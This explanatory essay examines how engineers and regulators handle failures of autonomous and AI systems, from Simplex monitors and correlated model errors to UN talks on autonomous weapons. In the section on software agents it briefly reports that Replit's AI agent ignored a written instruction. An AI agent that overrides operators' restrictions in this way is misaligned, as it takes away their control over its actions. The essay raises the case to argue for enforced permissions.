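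| What a faulty machine may do | Machines needed | To tolerate two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, and the others can detect it | f + 1 | 3 |
| Halt, but this looks like a network fault | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Anything, when all working machines have the same input | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Anything, when they must first agree on the input without signatures | 3f + 1 | 7 |

If faulty machines are known to halt detectably, the number of machines needed can fall from seven to three. But real processors don't simply halt when they fail, as Schneider (1984) noted. His paper *Byzantine Generals in Action* describes how to build a group of processors that does halt this way. To tolerate k failures, k + 1 processors run the same program, and up to 2k + 1 others store the results. The storage processors accept a result only if all k + 1 copies agree. Otherwise, they signal the program to halt.

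A group designed to tolerate one failure (k = 1) needs up to five processors to imitate a single processor that halts when it fails. If more than k processors fail, the group may do anything, and no finite amount of hardware removes that possibility. Schneider therefore advised designers of life-critical systems to allow for Byzantine failures, because a design that relies on machines halting may fail when they don't.

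### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can also restrict the failures of a single machine. The usual method is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts, which work together as follows:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system.
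2. A monitor repeatedly checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe if it took over now.
3. If that is about to stop being true, the monitor gives control to the backup.

Suppose the backup for a delivery robot does nothing but brake. If the robot is moving at speed v, takes a time τ to react and slows at a rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, d is 1.4 metres. The monitor can let the network steer freely until an obstacle ahead is 1.4 metres away, and then brake. Engineers don't need to know why the network headed for the obstacle, so one rule covers thousands of failure modes.

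The rule works only if the figures in the formula are correct. On ice, the robot might slow at only 0.5 metres per second squared and need 4.4 metres to stop. The monitor would then brake three metres too late, even though the engineers had proved that it worked. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that a formally verified controller can behave unsafely when the proof relies on an incorrect model of the world.

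If the makers assumed ice everywhere, the robot would brake 4.4 metres from every obstacle and would hardly move on a busy pavement. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this trade-off. The system calculates the safe region for current conditions as it runs, and it can switch between several backups. It kept a mobile robot safe during deliberately introduced faults and when a network trained by imitation was in control. A robot using this approach on ice would still have to recognise the ice.

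A monitor also catches only what its designers could specify and its sensors can detect. The robot in the earlier example that followed a child into a school could have kept 1.4 metres from every obstacle. Engineers can write a precise rule about distance much more easily than one about where a robot should not go. If the monitor and the network share a camera, both may fail to detect a glass door.

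The backup also has to be switched on. The emergency braking system that came with Uber's test car did much the same job as a Simplex backup, but it was off when the car hit Elaine Herzberg.

### Limits on where and when a system operates

Engineers can avoid some failures by keeping a system out of the conditions that cause them. For self-driving cars, they call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. It might include certain streets, daylight and dry weather. The owners need a list of these conditions, a way to measure them and a plan for what the system does when they no longer hold.

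These limits also define what the safety evidence covers. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for confidence in a system while it operates within its defined scope. Pan and colleagues add that the evidence applies only to the version tested. A company that changes an AI agent's model, instructions or tools needs to repeat the affected tests.

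The benefit depends on how well the system recognises that it has reached a limit. In an earlier example, snow covered the kerb in 10% of a robot's images, and its vision model was wrong on all of those and on 0.05% of the rest. Suppose the robot stops whenever it detects snow, and it detects 95% of the snowy images. The error rate falls from about 10% across all images to 0.6% across the remaining ones. That is still about 12 times the rate without snow, because the 5% of snowy images the robot misses cause most of the errors.

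In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) acknowledge that a system may struggle to detect the edge of its operating domain. They suggest adding a safety margin by designing the system to cope with conditions somewhat beyond those expected. They also consider how to validate these domains an open research question.

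Engineers restrict software agents mostly through permissions. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while giving it no more authority than an untrusted account. Separate software that the agent can't override should enforce these limits, because an agent can ignore a written instruction, as Replit's did.

### Declining to act

A system can also set limits case by case by acting only when it is confident enough. The threshold depends on the costs. Suppose a robot's confidence that it can cross a road safely is c, a bad crossing costs L and waiting costs A. If the confidence is accurate, the expected cost of crossing is (1 − c)L, so the robot should cross only if

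(1 − c)L < A, or c > 1 − A/L

If a bad crossing is 1,000 times as costly as waiting, the robot needs to be more than 99.9% confident.

Abstention requires confidence scores that separate successes from failures, and a threshold this high also requires them to be well calibrated at the top of the scale. By the rule of three, confirming 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 crossings without a failure, all made at that level of confidence. Unfamiliar inputs are the most worrying because a model may be just as confident about a picture unlike any in its training data, in which case the robot will cross when it most needs to wait.

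A person or another system also has to handle the cases that the system declines. Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco partly because they sent requests for help faster than people could answer them. A company that raises its confidence threshold should expect more requests, and many may arrive at once if the same rainstorm lowers every robot's confidence below the threshold.

### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

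All these measures work better if engineers know which conditions are dangerous. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles, covers hazards that can arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as built but be unable to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. Faults such as a failed chip fall under another standard, ISO 26262.

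The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers try to make both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios rare enough to leave an acceptable risk. The work has roughly four steps:

1. List the weaknesses of the design and the conditions that could expose them, such as low sun or reflections on a wet road.
2. Test the car in those conditions, then improve the design or restrict where it can drive.
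3. Search for hazardous scenarios missing from the list, for example with long road tests, randomly varied simulations and reports from cars in service.
4. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The third step is a search for unseen failure modes, so it has the same difficulties as testing System B, and no amount of searching can show that engineers have found them all. Finding a new hazard is still useful, because engineers can then add a rule to the monitor, change the operating limits or collect more training data.

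### Why copies can fail together

Engineers also protect systems with backup components. If one braking computer fails on 1 trip in 1,000 and a second fails independently at the same rate, both fail on 1 trip in a million. In general, if n copies fail independently, each with probability p, the probability that they all fail is pⁿ.

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several copies at once. Suppose a share β of each computer's failures has a cause that always disables both. The probability that both fail is then about

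βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two redundant copies fails with probability p = 1/1,000, and a fraction β = 10% of those failures have a cause that disables both, then both fail about 1 time in 10,000. That is a hundred times more likely than if the failures were independent. Adding more copies barely helps if the same causes disable them too, because the probability of a shared failure, βp, stays the same. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

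A software fault that makes one copy of a program fail on a given input will usually make every identical copy fail on it. *GURU* reports that such shared faults are the main concern about common-cause failure in nuclear plants with digital controls. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor in systems with learned parts.

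#### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the experiment that Butler and Finelli cited, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently fail independently. From the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile. The students did not discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs.

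The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the others each failed on less than 1% of the inputs. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This second mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

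The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short and written mostly by people with little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of using several versions of a program criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that some of the critics had misdescribed it. They had originally concluded only that several versions might still improve reliability, but by less than if the versions failed independently.

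*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Agents from five companies wrote 69 versions in three programming languages, and 21 of these failed the acceptance test. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) compared the number of joint failures with the number expected if the versions failed independently. The Pascal versions failed together on 426 inputs, compared with about 6 expected. The figures were 424 and 6 for Rust, and 424 and 57 for Python. The similar numbers of joint failures suggest that much the same inputs were difficult in every language.

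#### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Using language models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

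| | Same wrong answer | Expected if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often in their errors. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. Tempting wrong options probably also contribute. Whatever the cause, a company that relies on several models still has the problem that they can make the same errors.

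In a simulation of hiring, Kim and colleagues had each firm interview the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have gotten none.

Having several models vote on an answer doesn't necessarily make a system more reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

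Two copies can still be useful if the system treats disagreement as an alarm, as the Swedish signals do. Unlike a monitor with a fixed rule, a comparison can catch a failure nobody specified. Comparing two models from the Helm leaderboard would flag every question that only one of them got wrong, but would miss, on average, about 60% of the questions that both got wrong.

### When the safe state is unsafe

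A fail-safe design needs a state that does no harm, but some systems have no state that is safe in every situation. A train can usually stop at a red signal, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects, which is acceptable because the crew have backup procedures for flying and landing without it. Schneider similarly points out that when a computer's results are due by a deadline, halting after a failure isn't enough, and another machine has to detect the failure and take over the work in time.

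The missile program in Knight and Leveson's experiment kept the launch button locked unless all the relevant conditions were met. A locked button prevents an accidental launch, but it is dangerous if a real missile is coming. Whether the locked or unlocked state is safe therefore depends on facts that the program may have got wrong.

The Cruise car in San Francisco moved to the kerb after its collision. That would be sensible after most crashes, but the car dragged the woman who was trapped underneath it. During the power cut, each Waymo car was being cautious by waiting for confirmation, but together the waiting cars blocked traffic. Engineers can give a car several fallbacks, such as stopping in its lane, pulling over or clearing the junction. The software then has to choose between them, and it can choose wrongly in the same unfamiliar situations that made a fallback necessary.

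## Whether a low failure rate is enough

Safeguards reduce the harm a system can do, but some failures remain, and someone has to decide whether the system is good enough to use. One way to decide is to compare it with the alternatives and choose whichever does the least harm, even if nobody can predict how that option will fail.

### The argument from expected harm

Let pᵢ be the probability that a run ends in failure mode i, as before, and let sᵢ be the harm that such a failure does, measured in deaths, injuries or money. The expected harm per run is

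H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_N s_N

This formula does not depend on whether anyone foresaw a failure. A pedestrian's death counts the same whether the accident was bizarre or familiar. If all failures do about the same harm, H is proportional to the failure rate, and the system that fails least often is the safest.

People fail unpredictably too. A driver may fall asleep, misread a sign or swerve because of a wasp, and no licensing authority lists these possibilities before issuing a licence. An examiner watches the learner drive for less than an hour, and society relies on accident statistics for risks the test doesn't reveal.

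Refusing a safer system because its failures are strange can also lead to deaths. Suppose a country's drivers cover 100 billion miles a year and cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013. About 1,090 people die each year. If a self-driving system with half that death rate could do all the driving, each year spent trying to understand its remaining failures before using it would mean about 545 more deaths. Countries may soon face this choice, since by Waymo's own count its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

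### Accuracy without explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar view of medical AI in 2019. Some of the most accurate diagnostic programs are neural networks whose workings nobody can explain, and critics wanted doctors to prefer simpler models they could understand. London replied that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain.

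Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk. London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* adds that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods.

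*“Just” accuracy?* acknowledges the value of London's reminder about the limits of medical knowledge, but argues that fairness requires explanations when AI allocates medical resources. A patient who loses an intensive-care bed to someone else may deserve a better reason than that the program is usually right.

London's argument is about explanations of how a program works, which are different from forecasts of when it will fail. A doctor may not know how a program reads scans but still know from tests that it misses small tumours in dense tissue. London's own proposals require this kind of knowledge. He wants regulators to restrict each program to tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy, and developers to look for the conditions in which it is no longer accurate.

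A low error rate on one task does not show that a system is safe to use for another. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the same prediction to decide who could go home would have discharged people in great danger.

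### Tolerable errors in war

Military robots are a harder case because the civilians they endanger have not agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, nevertheless argue that an army may use robots that sometimes kill civilians by mistake. Their argument uses a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability a system ought to have. This level depends on the system's value, what it costs to build, how much harm its failures would do and who would suffer that harm.

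They set two conditions. The risk of unjust death that civilians face from an army that includes robots must be lower than the risk from an army made up only of people, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller think it matters who bears the risk, not just how many people die. They compare four policies for a case in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which gives 40 expected deaths. The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

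| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than policy E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that others can be safer. Simpson and Müller object to this. They compare robots to policy G, which benefits everyone, although unequally, because the army's own soldiers would no longer be at risk and the civilians' risk would fall. Policy H would be fairer, but no army can choose it, because robots remove all the risk to the soldiers they replace and only some of the risk to civilians.

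The comparison with G holds only if the risk falls for every group of civilians. A robot might hardly ever harm townspeople but often mistake farmers carrying long tools for gunmen. The average risk could then fall while the farmers' risk rose, as under policy F. If a robot has thousands of failure modes that nobody has seen, its makers can't know which groups those failures would affect, so a low average is not enough to meet Simpson and Müller's own standard.

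Simpson and Müller acknowledge that experts disagree about whether r₂ would be lower than r₁. The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects that it would, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argues the opposite. Simpson and Müller think robots are most likely to pass where civilians are few or easy to identify, as in air-to-air combat, or when the targets are tanks with a distinctive heat signature and shape. They favor regulating the robots rather than banning them.

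### Harms that nobody has listed

To calculate H, someone needs the severity of each failure mode as well as its probability. Suppose two delivery robots both fail on 1 trip in 10,000. The first robot's failures always make a parcel late, at a cost of £10. The second robot's failures are the same, except that 1 in 10,000 of them starts a battery fire that costs £10 million. The first robot's expected cost is 0.1p per trip. For the second, the fires add

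£10,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10p

The second robot therefore does about 100 times as much damage on average, but in a test of a million trips, there is a 99% chance that no fire would occur and the two robots would look identical.

Companies can partly answer this objection by measuring harm instead of failures. They can count injuries per mile without listing the ways injuries happen. Common harms soon show up in this count, but rare disasters don't. By the rule of three, the second robot's makers would need 300 million trips without a fire to show that fires happen on fewer than 1 trip in 100 million.

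A physical limit can be better evidence. If no failure can do more harm than s_max, then

H ≤ P(F) × s_max

whatever the failure modes are. A robot that weighs ten kilograms and moves at walking pace can't do as much damage in a collision as a lorry, and nobody needs to foresee the collision to know this. The limit must cover every kind of harm, though, and a light, slow robot may still have a battery that can catch fire.

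### A thousand vehicles on one day

The failure rate of one vehicle also does not show whether many will fail together. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, an average of one fails each day. If a shared problem, such as an expired security certificate, causes every failure, all 1,000 fail on the same day and none fail on the other 999.

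| | Independent failures | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per vehicle | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If N vehicles each fail with probability p on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, the variance of the daily number of failures is

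Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 vehicles, a correlation of only 0.01 between failures makes the variance in the number of failures about 11 times as large as it would be if the vehicles failed independently. An engineer who compared two vehicles would probably never notice such a weak correlation.

If ten tow trucks can each clear one vehicle a day, the company with independent failures will almost never run out of trucks. The other company will one day have 1,000 vehicles stop together, and 990 will still be blocking the streets after the trucks have cleared ten, possibly in front of ambulances. The thousandth stopped vehicle may do more harm than the first, so multiplying the failure rate per vehicle by the harm of a single breakdown gives the wrong answer.

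The argument from expected harm can still answer this objection if the company calculates the harm for the whole fleet, but the company will have much less evidence for that calculation. Suppose all 1,000 vehicles run for 100 days without a failure. If vehicles fail independently, this gives 100,000 vehicle-days of evidence, and the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 per 100,000 vehicle-days. For a cause that stops the whole fleet, the same record gives only 100 days of evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 days in 100.

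The risk of many systems failing at once also weakens the comparison with people. Snow or a public holiday can affect many human drivers at once, but a faulty software update can give every vehicle in a fleet the same fault overnight. Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk less than one might expect, because language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

### Opponents who look for failures

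A failure rate depends on how often the triggering situations arise, and an opponent can make them arise more often. The Go program KataGo rarely lost to ordinary players but lost most of its games against a program trained to beat it. Likewise, a delivery robot might stop when it sees a certain pattern of stripes that appears on one trip in a million. A thief who discovers this can print the pattern on a card and use it to stop any of these robots.

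Testers can measure a more useful failure rate by hiring people to attack the system. That rate depends on the attackers' skill and time, so it may be higher against someone more determined. A trick that fools one human driver may not fool the next, but the striped card will probably stop every robot with the same software.

Whether a low failure rate is enough depends on who would gain from a failure. Few people have a reason to make a program misread a chest scan. In war, the enemy has a strong reason to look for mistakes, so a failure rate measured in peacetime is a poor guide to how often they will occur.

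### Supervisors who don't know where to look

As with agents A and B, checking a small share of the work can be enough if people know which part to check. A supervisor who knows that a robot fails only at one underpass can watch it there and be ready to stop it. If the failure could happen anywhere and the supervisor can watch only 1% of trips, the supervisor has a 1% chance of watching when it happens.

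The company can answer this objection by measuring how often the robot and its supervisor fail as a team. That rate will be far lower for the robot that fails only at the underpass. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* similarly proposes asking whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task and user, rather than in general. If a robot's own failure rate is low enough, nobody needs to watch it, so the objection applies to systems whose makers rely on a person to catch mistakes.

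### Blame for failures nobody foresaw

A lower failure rate means fewer victims, but it doesn't settle who is to blame for the harm that remains. In negligence law, that often depends on what the defendant could have foreseen, though courts don't usually require the exact accident to have been foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords found for the boy because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable kind of injury.

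By that reasoning, a company whose robot hits a cyclist could be liable even if nobody had imagined the combination of glare, rain and a reflective jacket that caused the collision. The company would have a better defence if the kind of harm were new.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could be responsible for an unjust killing by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. In his view, the designers could not predict what the weapon would do, the commander did not order the killing, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Simpson and Müller reply with the example of child soldiers. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility, but the adults who armed the child are responsible for the killings that follow, because they knew what was likely to happen.

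They do accept a narrower gap in responsibility. If a weapon meets its tolerance level and still kills a civilian by mistake, they think nobody is to blame. They compare this with a bridge that meets every reasonable standard but collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Public authorities would still be to blame if they had failed to regulate the weapon, engineers if they had built it badly, and commanders if they had used it outside its specified limits.

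Those limits are easy to write for a bridge, because engineers can state the heaviest lorry allowed on it and the temperatures the bridge must withstand. Nobody can list all the conditions to avoid for a system with very many unknown failure modes. Simpson and Müller's other example, the malaria drug Mefloquine, may be more like such a system. One patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug is worse than it should be, and regulators have to judge it by how many patients have them. The company that sells the drug may owe compensation even if the company did nothing wrong.

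Lawmakers can use the same approach for robots by making manufacturers pay for harm whether or not they could have foreseen it. This would compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. It would not satisfy those who want someone punished, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge.

### How rules treat the two properties

In May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, especially because of their indiscriminate effects. It meant weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. On this view, a low failure rate doesn't make a weapon acceptable if its users can't foresee what it will do.

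The US Department of Defense asks for both predictability and reliability but does not ban weapons for being unpredictable. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires realistic testing to show that weapons function as anticipated, even against adversaries who adapt. The weapons must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get operator input before continuing. The directive sets no numerical limit for either property.

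The UN expert group drafted elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. Its working draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), proposed to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also proposed that states restrict the kinds of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.

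This wording concerns effects, so it is closer to Holland Michel's predictability of outcomes than to technical predictability. If a weapon can attack only twice, within one hour and one square kilometre of empty sea, its commander might be able to limit its effects without knowing any of its failure modes, provided that those limits don't fail.

An earlier draft did not use the words "predictability" or "reliability". Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at a January meeting wanted them back. The July 2026 draft included them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that draft's requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable".

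The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed from the final version, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text.

An automatic transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records some of the reactions. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that such weapons could reduce harm, a version of the argument from expected harm. The adopted text no longer uses the word "predictability", but it keeps part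 of the idea, since the group's chair said it still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

The report then went to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group works. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave an expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

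The conference chose the verb "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure.

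The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity, and again called for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It pointed to a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The new mandate allows delegates to restore the wording on predictability and reliability, but any one of them could block it.

### Why predictability is hard to put a number on

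Aviation regulators can require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Nobody has an equally simple threshold for predictability, and words such as "adequately" don't specify how predictable a system must be.

One problem is how detailed a forecast has to be. Nearly every serious failure will fit a manufacturer's prediction that its weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, but almost none will have been predicted if the forecast has to be as specific as the weapon mistaking a tractor for a missile launcher on wet clay. A rule would have to specify whose forecast counts and how detailed it must be. The right level of detail depends on what the commander can do with the forecast.

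Regulators could instead limit the share of failures that are of a new kind, using the Good–Turing estimate. With 100 recorded failures, the estimate's typical error can be as large as 8 percentage points, which is too large to check a limit of, say, 5%. Lowering that maximum to 2 points would take about 1,500 failures. The more reliable a system is, the more runs it needs to produce enough failures to show that they are predictable. A weapon that fails on 1 run in 10,000 would need 15 million runs to produce 1,500 failures, and a weapon ten times as reliable would need 150 million.

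Regulators could avoid some of these problems by making manufacturers write down, before an independent test, where and how they expect a weapon to fail. The testers would then count the failures that the forecast missed. This would be fairer than asking afterwards whether a failure was foreseeable, because almost any failure seems obvious once it has happened. But a reliable weapon might not fail at all during the test, and the testers would then have no failures to compare with the forecast.

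Rules can work without numerical thresholds, as humanitarian law does when it forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage but gives no figure for "excessive". But under the December 2025 draft, each state would review the legality of its own weapons, and the draft only encouraged states to share their review practices. Two states could therefore test the same weapon, get the same results and disagree about whether anyone can anticipate its effects.
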